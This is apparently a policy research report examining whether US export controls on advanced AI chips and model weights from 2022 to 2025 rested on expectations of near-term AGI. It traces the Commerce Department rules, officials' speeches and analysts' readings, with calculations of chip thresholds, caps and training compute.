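The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release gave much the same justification as the preamble. Under Secretary Alan Estevez, the bureau's head, said in it that he wanted to keep technologies with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services. Kendler repeated China's 2030 goal for AI and said that China was using its capabilities to track its citizens and modernise its forces.

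Six days later, BIS also adopted the lead argument. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS said at a public briefing on 13 October, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, that the controls reflected a new approach, and it cited Sullivan's phrase "as large of a lead as possible". Analysts also used his speech to interpret the rule. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quoted him to explain why the controls were a fundamental change of strategy.

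On 27 October, Estevez took questions at length at another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). He said the rule targeted the chips needed for the best sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons, and for AI that China was "already using" to suppress its own people. He did not mention AGI or say when AI might reach any new level of capability.

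The moderator asked Estevez why BIS had acted in October instead of waiting for the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies also make chipmaking machines. "The timing just worked out, frankly," he replied. He said that the rule was very complex and was ready, and that acting first would show allies that the United States was prepared to bear some of the cost. He had said earlier that BIS moved when it did for national security reasons, but did not specify any. The public case for acting that month did not include short AGI timelines, although the moderator's question gave Estevez a clear opportunity to cite them. He might have had reasons not to do so in front of reporters.

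Another questioner asked whether the chip threshold would rise as technology improved. Estevez expected it to stay the same. If, hypothetically, the best chips doubled in performance every two years and the limit stayed at the level of today's best, China could buy chips half as good as the best after two years, a quarter as good after four, and one thirty-second as good after ten. A fixed limit therefore restricts China little at first and much more later, which suits a decade-long contest better than one that may end in two or three years.

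Officials also denied that they were aiming at China's economy. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked Estevez whether BIS had considered that the rule might harm China's economy more than its military. Estevez said such effects could be a consideration but national security would outweigh them. He stressed that China could still make less advanced chips for washing machines and car airbags. Kendler told her advisory committee that BIS had based the rule on national security and foreign policy, "not economic considerations". If officials feared that AI would transform China's economy, they did not give that as a reason for the rule.

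### Do the rule and the speech pass the three tests?

The rule passes none of these tests. BIS named uses of AI, such as surveillance and military planning, but did not mention any level of capability that AI had yet to reach. The 2030 date it cited is China's goal, not a forecast about AI, and the rest of the case doesn't depend on it. BIS's main claims would have been just as strong if AI had stopped improving on the day the rule came out, because they described things China was already doing.

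Sullivan's speech comes closer to stating an AGI timeline but does not give one either. He described computing as a source of discoveries across science, which is a broad effect rather than a level of AI capability. He gave a rough time horizon, "the coming decade," but applied it equally to biotechnology and clean energy and did not say how quickly AI would advance. His argument does not depend on that speed, because a country that considered these technologies important would still want a large lead even if they took thirty years to show their full importance.

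Sullivan said in the speech that the strategic environment had changed, and the change he described was in China's ambitions. He described a competitor that was "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and had almost limitless resources to spend on the attempt. His remark about the changed environment is the only part of the speech that could reflect a belief in short timelines, since someone who expected transformative AI soon might have said the same thing. He has since said that he took the possibility of short timelines seriously while in office.

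In the rule, BIS objected to particular uses of chips. Sullivan went further and wanted the largest possible lead in the underlying technology, whatever China did with it. He valued that technology for economic growth and scientific discovery as well as for weapons. BIS could have put at least the military part of his argument in the preamble, because ECRA lists preserving "qualitative military superiority" among its purposes. BIS left that part out, but then used Sullivan's words at its briefing.

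The choice between the two arguments affects when the controls could end. If the controls are a response to China's misuse of chips, the United States could in principle relax them once the misuse stopped, but if the aim is to keep the largest possible lead, no change in China's behaviour would be enough. Estevez gave both answers in the conversation published by CNAS. He first said his review of controls on China would finish "when the Chinese change their behavior". When a reporter asked what China would have to do, he listed threats to its neighbours, human rights abuses, theft of intellectual property and economic coercion, and then said changing China's behaviour was not his job.

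## How did the stated reasons change in October 2023 and December 2024?

In these two rounds of controls, BIS kept its reasons about China's military and also began to treat advanced AI models as a danger in their own right. In October 2023 it warned about "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones, and in December 2024 it listed four harms that advanced AI could cause. It did not say in either round when the most dangerous models would arrive.

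### A new way to measure chips

Nvidia could avoid the October 2022 licence requirement by slowing a chip's links to other chips without reducing its computing power. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but moved 400 gigabytes a second over its links instead of 600. The H800 was a similar variant of the H100.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released one rule on chips and another on chipmaking equipment. The chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the limit on data-transfer speed. BIS explained that some uncontrolled chips had turned out to be nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. In the preamble, BIS mistakenly told one commenter that it was keeping the limit, but the new text of entry 3A090 has none.

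BIS now relied on total processing performance, with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains an AI model. The industry counts this as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. The A800 can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800 that BIS carried over from 2022. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

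If BIS had limited only TPP, customers could have used another workaround: buying more chips that were each a little weaker. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon (only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts). The A800 has about 826 square millimetres of it and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design into three smaller chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density would still have been about 6.0, and the new rule would have covered all three. Four smaller chips, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would have escaped the rule, but chips spend more time passing data to one another as a developer uses more of them.

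| Data-centre chips | Thresholds | Rule for exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower tier | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

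BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, which exempted most gaming hardware. In 2023 BIS explained that it had revised the thresholds to make sure they covered chips for AI training, whereas in 2022 outsiders had to infer its concern with AI training from the thresholds themselves.

### Frontier models in the October 2023 preambles

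BIS began the chip rule with familiar concerns about weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance. It added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of all three, and that China wanted such models so it could surpass the American military.

Later in the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" particularly problematic. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" means that it has both civilian and military applications. BIS said that frontier models had the most significant potential for advanced warfare, and gave examples such as unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks.

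These are all still military uses, and BIS still had China in mind, but the link between the chips and the weapons had become less direct. In 2022 BIS mostly described China running its military software and simulations on advanced chips. In the new account, the chips would be used to train a general model, and the model would help with the weapons. This account depends more on how good AI models become.

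It also helped BIS with an awkward objection. One commenter cited research showing that China's military systems mainly use older chips, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons did. The concession weakens the claim that advanced chips matter because they go into weapons. It weakens the claim about models much less, since a model trained in a data centre could improve a missile that contains only old chips.

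Two of the questions BIS put to the public show how worried it had become about large-scale training. BIS asked whether it should regulate cloud companies whose customers develop large foundation models, perhaps those above some threshold of training compute. It also asked for ideas for hardware that could not take part in large training runs, such as a group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data quickly among themselves but send or receive no more than one gigabyte a second outside the group. BIS suggested it could exempt such products from the chip controls altogether, and noted that buyers could still use them to train AI at a small or medium scale.

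A Chinese military laboratory could do a lot with 256 fast chips, including training a system to recognise tanks in photographs. This exemption would therefore make more sense to an agency worried about the largest models than to one worried mainly about present military uses. BIS was only asking for comments, so the idea reflects the thinking of some of its staff rather than a government decision.

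The stated reasons for the equipment rule changed less. In the introduction to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated the 2022 points about faster military decisions, electronic warfare and jamming, and referred to "advanced AI to support military applications" without mentioning frontier or foundation models. BIS did give a better reason for restricting memory, which it had barely justified the year before. It said future weapon systems would need to store large amounts of data and retrieve it fast.

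The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the chip controls beyond China to countries on its lists for national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes, except for close partners. It did this to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, citing public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. For most of the added countries, BIS said it would generally approve licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. So BIS was not yet arguing that it would be dangerous for those countries themselves to have powerful AI.

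### Memory and machines in December 2024

The rule of 2 December 2024 dealt mainly with China's efforts to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that Chinese leaders wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry and that state media had called chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion. BIS had also found that Chinese companies were still buying chipmaking machines produced outside the United States with American technology.

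BIS responded with two new foreign direct product rules. One covered certain advanced machines going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and the other covered a wider range of equipment going to particular companies on the Entity List. Under the second rule, BIS presumed that every chip in the world was made partly with American tools, so a foreign machine containing a single chip could fall under US jurisdiction. BIS largely exempted shipments from listed partner countries that could impose their own controls.

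BIS said advanced chips mattered because they pack more computing power into a small space, which the next generation of autonomous weapons would need, and because they allow the enormous scale that supercomputers and advanced AI require. It also said AI models had shown "striking performance improvements" and could "alter the nature of warfare".

That last phrase is a large claim, since AI that altered the nature of warfare might well count as transformative AI. But BIS supported it with a modest ability that large models already had in 2024: reading a great deal of information quickly and turning it into short, usable points. BIS described how armies might use that ability and did not predict a new one.

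The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the new control on high-bandwidth memory almost entirely by citing four harms that advanced AI and supercomputing could enable: military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction made by non-experts, cyber attacks and mass surveillance.

The control also had a simpler industrial purpose. A Chinese company that designs its own AI chips still needs memory for them, and foreign firms made the best memory. Two days after the rule came out, the chairman of the House China Select Committee (2024) wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the memory controls were important and would make it harder for China to manufacture its own advanced chips. This focus on China's chip industry fits the rest of the December rule better than the four harms do, since BIS said much the same there about machines.

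### Where the four harms came from

In 2022 BIS had described most of these dangers as things China was doing, but by December 2024 it was describing them as things advanced AI could do, and it kept that description in the diffusion rule.

| Harm | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024, repeated in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence uses | China is improving its planning, logistics and electronic warfare | Frontier models could run unmanned combat systems and recognise targets | Advanced AI can enable military and intelligence applications |
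| Weapons of mass destruction | China designs and tests nuclear weapons on supercomputers | Models could improve the design and use of such weapons | Advanced AI can make it easier for non-experts to develop them |
| Cyber attacks | Not among the main uses listed | Last in a list of warfare uses | Advanced AI can support powerful offensive operations |
| Surveillance | China tracks its citizens with AI tools | Advanced chips support high-tech surveillance | Advanced AI can assist mass surveillance that violates human rights |

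The stated reasons changed most for weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 the concern was that Chinese state laboratories would use supercomputers to develop them. By the end of 2024 it was that "non-experts" would do so with the help of AI chatbots. The later concern does not apply to China's nuclear weapons designers, who are experts and had built a bomb by 1964.

BIS did not explain how keeping memory chips from China would stop amateurs. It could have argued that Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which anyone can download and misuse. But the same model released in France or California would be just as dangerous, so this harm is a reason to control powerful AI everywhere, even though it first appeared in a rule aimed mainly at China.

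BIS probably took some of its December 2024 wording from the White House. On 30 October 2023, less than two weeks after the October rules came out, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined dual-use foundation models by the serious risks they might pose. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, and evading human control through deception. BIS's December 2024 list includes the first two in very similar language but leaves out the third, the one most closely associated with people who expect AGI soon.

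### Did BIS argue from the speed of AI progress?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to an argument about AI timelines in its reply to a comment on the 2022 rule. The commenter had quoted Sullivan's speech about keeping as large a lead as possible. BIS answered that the 2022 controls "resulted from the speed of the technological advancements" that could serve the most sensitive security activities and human rights abuses. This added a reason to those in the 2022 preamble, which had focused on what China was doing. But BIS was describing past progress and did not say how fast AI would improve. In the next sentence, it said the controls were needed to address "current" threats.

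Another commenter expected China to come under growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI as the technology became more important and foreign chips pulled further ahead of those China could get. BIS acknowledged the comment and replied by citing military-civil fusion and the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, for which it had put local police agencies on the Entity List in 2019. The comment could have supported an argument based on short AGI timelines, but BIS did not make one.

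The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave reasons other than AGI timelines for acting urgently. In the equipment rule, it cited the "urgency and criticality" of its security concerns to explain why it would not wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. In the chip rule, it said it had moved quickly in 2022 because six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

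The long-range date in the December 2024 preamble, 2049, is China's target for building a world-class military, not a forecast about AI. The phrase "striking performance improvements" refers to past progress.

BIS had moved a long way towards the capability-risk argument without making a timeline argument. By December 2024 it had named a fairly specific capability, AI that helps non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, so it met the first test for a timeline argument. It did not meet the second, because it did not say when models would have that capability or how fast they were approaching it. The third is less clear-cut than it was in 2022, when the case would have been just as strong if AI had stopped improving. By late 2024 part of the case would have been weaker if AI had stopped improving, since models might never have become much use to an amateur. But the case would still have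 held if officials had expected such models only in 2045.

### What Raimondo said in public

Raimondo, whose department includes BIS, was blunter than the bureau's drafters. "We cannot let China get these chips," she said in December 2023, while asking for more money to run the controls (Martin, 2023). She warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get under a limit and it still let China do advanced AI, she would control it the next day. The A800, one such redesign, had stayed on sale for about a year.

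On a visit to the Philippines in March 2024, she said that the United States would "do whatever it takes" to keep cutting-edge chips from China and might tighten the controls (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024, *U.S. will 'do whatever it takes' to curb China's access*). Her remarks show how much she wanted the controls to work, but not what she thought AI would become.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's best-known remark sounds like a reversal. In the December rule, BIS wrote that its equipment controls "have been effective". Less than three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal published *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a ‘Fool’s Errand’* (Ward and Fitch, 2024), an interview in which she said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that efforts to restrict China's access to technology had not held back the country's progress.

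The rest of the interview softens the contradiction. Raimondo still thought it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing, but considered export controls little more than "speed bumps". She put more faith in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $53 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. "The only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them," she said, as quoted by Asia Times, and that meant running faster and innovating more. This is a lead argument, like Sullivan's in 2022, but Sullivan had presented export controls as an important way to keep the lead, while Raimondo thought them much less useful than investment. She also had an interest in promoting that investment, since her department was handing out the CHIPS Act money and a new administration would take over in four weeks.

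A delay matters less the longer the contest is expected to last. Raimondo's preference for factories and research, which take many years to produce results, makes more sense in a long contest. Someone who expected AGI by 2027 would be unlikely to have dismissed even a one-year delay as a speed bump.

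## What was the "critical window" in the January 2025 diffusion rule?

On 12 January 2025, eight days before President Trump took office, a senior White House official told reporters on a call that the United States was in a "critical window" in AI. The official said American models were six to 18 months ahead of China's and that every minute counted. On the same call, Sullivan passed on a forecast from AI developers that their systems would soon exceed human abilities in several sciences. BIS released the diffusion rule the next day and wrote much more cautiously in it about the future of AI.

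### What officials said about the pace of AI in late 2024

President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. Most of it instructs agencies on using AI and protecting the companies that make it, but it opens with reasons to expect AI to keep improving. It concedes that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, then names four drivers of recent progress: better algorithms, more efficient chips, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger sets of training data. It says these show "little sign of abating" and that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". This passage does not say how powerful AI might become, or by when. The memorandum is more definite about rivals, stating that they are working hard to catch up and might soon devote resources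 to research that American developers could not match without government support.

Sullivan presented the memorandum the same day at the National Defense University in Washington. In 2022 he had treated AI as one part of computing, alongside chips and quantum machines. Now he said the frontier of AI was advancing faster than that of other technologies (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). His example was protein folding. By 2018 researchers had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, largely by hand. Four years later Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions of proteins, almost every one known to science.

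Sullivan was just as struck by how little anyone knew about what came next. He had asked scientists and the heads of AI companies, and their answers varied widely. Some expected capabilities to grow exponentially and thought this could happen "well within this decade", which would put the country close to one of the largest technological shifts in history. Others thought that AI had reached a plateau or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan said his job was to prepare for the whole range of possibilities in "2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond".

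This claim is weaker than a timeline argument but consistent with one. A government can guard against the early arrival of transformative AI without expecting it. How much it should give up to do so depends on how likely early arrival is, and Sullivan didn't give a probability.

Near the end of the speech, he previewed "a new global approach to AI diffusion", developed over a year of talks in the Situation Room and with allies and companies. It would manage exports of the chips needed for frontier models while giving other countries broad access to slightly less advanced computing power. So the basic design of the January rule existed by October.

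Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, avoided the subject of AGI when he spoke at CSIS on 9 December. According to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he described a shift from tools that do one task to general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion". He said such systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence". He said only one thing about pace, that the government had to move as fast as the technology or be left behind. Asked how officials should decide which countries get American chips, he said their main goal was to keep the chips from being diverted to China.

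Earlier in the conversation, his interviewer, Gregory Allen, who directs CSIS's AI centre, had pointed out that the law requires officials to give certain justifications in a preamble, but not to list everything on their minds. He asked whether frontier AI had been on Buchanan's mind in October 2022. Buchanan replied that he had been convinced of the importance of AI and computing power since before he joined the government, and that his colleagues could speak for themselves. He added that the facts about China's military use of American chips were indisputable, and "that's kind of all you need". He also doubted that dense export regulations were the place to look for an explanation of policy, which is a fair warning against relying on preambles alone. Still, Buchanan expressed only a belief that AI matters greatly for security, and did not say that AGI was near.

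### How the rule limited chips

Under the diffusion rule, exporting the most powerful AI chips to any country required a licence, though many buyers qualified for an exception. BIS sorted countries into three groups. The favoured group was the United States and 18 partners: ten European Union members, Norway, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based and operating there could buy without limit. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including allies such as Portugal and Israel, were in the middle group.

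BIS set most of the limits in units of TPP, so that they would cover any mix of chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The exemption for small orders was 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, so in H100s it comes to:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 chips

The same division turns the other limits in AGORA's copy of the rule into the round numbers that officials used in public.

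| Buyer outside the favoured and embargoed groups | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any company placing small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licence applicants in one country together | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government signs an agreement with the United States | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| An approved national firm, in each country where it has approval | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
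| An approved global firm, based in the United States or a partner country | 7% of its total computing power in any one country | Depends on the firm |

BIS would presume that it should approve a licence until a country reached its cap, and would refuse licences after that. Small orders and the chips of approved firms did not count towards the cap, so a country could end up hosting far more than 50,000. For comparison, Allen mentioned that Elon Musk's company xAI had recently built a data centre in Tennessee with 100,000 H100s.

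The 7% limit applied alongside two others. An approved global firm had to keep at least 75% of its controlled computing power in the United States and partner countries, and an American firm also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would therefore need at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 outside the United States and partner countries, with no more than 70,000 in a country such as India. In return, it would need only one authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere.

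Approved firms of both kinds also needed permission from BIS to train a model outside the favoured countries if it was large enough to fall under the rule's new control on model weights. They could run finished models there for customers, and could fine-tune them if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training.

The exemption for small orders loosened the rules for countries that BIS had brought under the controls in 2023, where exporters had sometimes waited a long time for permission to ship a few dozen chips. BIS was willing to let almost any company outside the embargoed countries buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. At 64-bit precision, which weapons simulations need, that many chips have a theoretical peak of about 114 petaflops, more than the 100 petaflops that BIS had used to define a supercomputer in 2022. BIS's main worry in the middle group must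 therefore have been much larger machines, or chips that went on to China.

### A cautious preamble and an urgent briefing

The general part of the preamble covers what AI models can do and who might misuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted a decade of progress in reasoning, coding and image recognition, and described AI agents that let laypeople write code or use scientific tools that once took specialist skill. BIS wrote only that "Performance improvements may continue" as developers increased the scale and efficiency of their models. It was more definite in the next sentence, writing that as capabilities continued to improve, the models *will* enable malicious actors to do things that pose profound risks.

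BIS described one of those risks in more detail than it had in December. A model trained on chemical or biological data could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice, which might let non-experts make weapons cheaply. BIS also cited an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report for the claim that AI might lower the barriers to making such weapons, for governments and others. This repeats the capability-risk argument with a better example, but BIS still gave no date for the risk.

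The documents published alongside the rule were no more specific. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Estevez went a little further than his bureau's preamble and said AI "will only grow more powerful". Sullivan's statement in the same press release was about preserving American leadership and stopping circumvention of the controls, and contained no forecast.

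On a call with reporters, Sullivan said many leading developers expected AI to outperform people in physics, biology, electrical engineering and other fields "in the very near future". He said this had profound implications for national security, and that the government therefore had a responsibility to preserve and extend American leadership, particularly over strategic competitors. Stoddart (2025), *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*, gives the fullest account of these remarks.

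In October he had described a range of expert opinion, but in the remarks that reporters quoted in January, he mentioned only the fast end of that range. He still attributed the forecast to developers, who have commercial reasons to make such predictions, and did not say that he shared it. But he used it as a reason for the rule, which none of the preambles since 2022 had done.

Raimondo cited more familiar risks on the same call. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) quoted her saying that adversaries could use AI to run nuclear simulations, develop biological weapons and advance their militaries.

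Defense One quoted an unnamed senior White House official as saying that the window was critical, "particularly vis-à-vis China", immediately before giving the estimate of six to 18 months. Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* attributed the phrase "critical time window" and the same estimate to Sullivan, so he was probably the unnamed official. It also reported that he was answering a question about whether the administration had consulted the incoming Trump team. He was therefore explaining only why the rule had to come out that week, not why the country needed it.

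### A shrinking lead, or powerful AI on the way?

A lead of six to 18 months can make a window critical for two different reasons. China might close the gap, and the United States would lose an advantage it wants to keep for its own sake. Or AI might become enormously powerful while the gap still exists, and whoever is ahead then would gain far more than a few months' head start usually brings.

The official's next remark fits the worry about China catching up. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* reports the official's warning that if the next administration froze the rule, China would stockpile American hardware and try to set up remote computing facilities in third countries. That would make every minute count even if AI improved slowly for the next thirty years, because each month of delay would let more chips through.

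Sullivan's forecast about physics, biology and electrical engineering fits the expectation of powerful AI. It meets two of the three tests for a timeline argument because it names a level of capability and a pace, though "very near future" is loose. It is harder to tell whether it meets the third, which is that the case for the rule would fail without it. Sullivan drew from the forecast a duty to stay ahead of strategic competitors, but he had already argued for that in 2022 without any forecast about AI.

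The rule's design offers some further evidence, starting with the caps. The White House fact sheet described the allowance for approved national firms as 320,000 chips over two years, and the schedule reaches that number at the start of 2027. The allowances run to the end of 2027. An agency with no view about AGI could easily have written this schedule, though it would also suit an official who expected transformative AI by the end of 2027 and so saw little need to plan for 2028. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a "three-year roadmap" that would give industry predictability. It attributes the lack of figures for later years to changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry.

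The growth of the allowances is the closest thing to a forecast in the chip limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm summary, explains that the allowances for national firms are set one generation behind what BIS thought necessary to train the most advanced models. The allowance rises eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. If BIS meant to keep the gap at one generation throughout, it expected the hardware used to train a leading model to grow about eightfold in those two years. This concerns only the amount of hardware, not what the models trained on it would be able to do.

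A moving limit also fits the argument for maintaining a US lead better than it fits a fear of one particular capability. If officials had thought that a certain amount of computing power would produce a dangerous model, they could have fixed the allowance below that amount. Instead they let it rise behind the frontier, so that an approved firm in the Gulf could have in 2027 roughly the computing power an American laboratory had needed one model generation earlier. Sullivan had rejected this kind of sliding scale for competitors in 2022, but the diffusion rule revived it for countries that were neither competitors nor close allies.

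Officials mostly defended "keeping frontier training at home", as the White House fact sheet put it, by comparing AI to industries the country had lost. Sullivan told reporters that AI capacity must not move offshore as chips and batteries had, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back. Buchanan had said much the same in December. The Lexington Institute's *Biden's Parting Shot on AI* quotes President Biden making the comparison in a speech at the State Department on the day the rule came out, in which he also said that AI could reshape "entire societies". Chip manufacturing left the United States over decades, so the analogy suggests a long contest. The restriction on training suggests otherwise, because a government that only wanted the industry at home would care about all data centres, including those that run finished models. By singling out the training of the very largest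 models, officials showed that they thought those models were special, though not how soon they expected a great leap.

BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with the new licence requirements, which is between a fifth and two thirds of the lead that the official had described. It gave data centres a year to meet its main security standards. BIS also let companies use some of the exceptions and authorisations at once, so parts of the rule that made trade easier could begin before the parts that restricted it. A Portuguese company, which had needed no licence under the 2023 rule, could go on buying H100s without limit until 15 May.

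The four-month delay is hard to reconcile with "every minute counts", whichever kind of window the official had in mind. BIS said companies needed time to study a complicated rule and comment on it. The timing suggests another reason. Raimondo told reporters that she fully expected the next administration might make changes, and a rule that took full effect in January would have forced it to enforce or suspend the restrictions in its first week. The delay gave the new officials until May to act, and the restrictions would take effect then if they did nothing. For an administration with a week left in office, that may have been the fastest course with any chance of lasting. If so, the delay reflected the administration's weak position and is very little evidence of when it expected AGI.

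### How analysts read the rule

Allen thought the rule rested on short timelines. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast recorded the day the rule was released, he called it a "break glass in case of emergency" tool. He said officials believed that a transformative moment in AI was only a handful of years away, and that this justified measures he admitted were pretty extreme.

His evidence came mainly from the AI companies. In December OpenAI had announced that its o3 model scored about 85% on a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. He said the best systems had scored about 5% a month earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AGI during Trump's term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, had just written that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners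 in most fields of science and engineering.

These predictions resemble the one Sullivan repeated to reporters, so Allen may well have been right about the mood in the White House that month. They are less useful for explaining where the rule came from. Sullivan had previewed its design in October, two months before OpenAI's o3 results, and the White House said it followed ten months of consultation. The o3 results could have strengthened officials' resolve to finish the rule, or given Sullivan a better line for the press, but they could not have been the original reason for it. Allen also gave other motives in the same conversation. Officials had told him that they chose the 18 partners partly for their record of preventing smuggling, which helps explain why some treaty allies were missing. He also described the caps as a carrot, since a country willing to separate its AI industry from China's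 could get more chips.

A later analysis from the same think tank, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, puts more weight on smuggling. It treats the caps as an admission that the United States cannot monitor every shipment. If BIS could not stop chips from leaking to China, it could at least leave fewer surplus chips in circulation. On this reading, the worldwide requirement helps enforce the older controls on China, and the case for it does not depend on AGI. This explains the caps on ordinary buyers well, but it explains less well why BIS would stop a trusted American company from training a large model in its own guarded data centre in Poland.

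Critics argued that the rule would weaken the US lead it was supposed to protect. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* described the limits as a shortage of computing power that the US government was imposing on about 150 countries, and predicted a cascade of unintended consequences. Nvidia complained that the rule would squander America's technological advantage. Both objections also figure in the rule's later repeal.

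Timelines matter a good deal to that dispute. The harm critics predicted would build up slowly, as foreign customers found other suppliers and their orders helped China's chip industry grow. The benefit would come early, because the rule would keep large clusters from being built outside the favoured countries. Someone who took the developers' "very near future" literally could accept most of the critics' predictions and still support the rule, while someone who expected AI progress to plateau would have good reason to side with Nvidia. Sullivan came close to making the case for the rule on these grounds when he followed the forecast with the duty to stay ahead. In the remarks that reporters quoted, though, he never said that near-term AI was worth a long-term loss of customers. He said the rule would both extend America's lead and spread the benefits of its AI around the world.

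## Why control model weights, and why at 10^26 operations?

BIS controlled model weights because whoever obtains them gets the result of a large training run without owning the chips. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS thought evasion through foreign subsidiaries was a greater risk with weights than with chips, because anyone with a copy can send weights abroad instantly.

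Holding the weights also gives more freedom than using a model over the internet. A developer can filter an online customer's requests or cut the customer off, but someone who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

In the diffusion rule, BIS created export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting them to any country required a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partner countries.

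An exception in the rule text in AGORA let companies from those favoured countries keep covered weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, as long as the facility met certain security standards. For example, Google could have put its best model in a data centre in Brazil, but would have had great trouble getting a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian bank.

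A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on controlled chips, so a French company training a model in France could need an American licence to export it. Gibson Dunn thought few closed models of that size would fall outside the rule, but doubted that all foreign developers would know about it or comply.

BIS did not restrict ordinary use of the models. Approved data-centre companies could keep selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, but BIS exempted permanent employees of companies from the favoured countries, so an Indian engineer on the staff of an American laboratory could keep working on its models.

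### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

A single H100 would take nearly 8,000 years, or about 2.9 million days, to perform 10^26 operations. This estimate assumes the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, because it spends much of a large training run waiting for data. Developers divide the work among many chips.

| H100s | For comparison | Time needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | One buyer's yearly small-order exemption | 4.7 years |
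| 30,000 | A large cluster for a single training run | Just over three months |
| 50,000 | The ordinary cap for a country in the middle group | Two months |
| 100,000 | xAI's data centre in Tennessee | One month |

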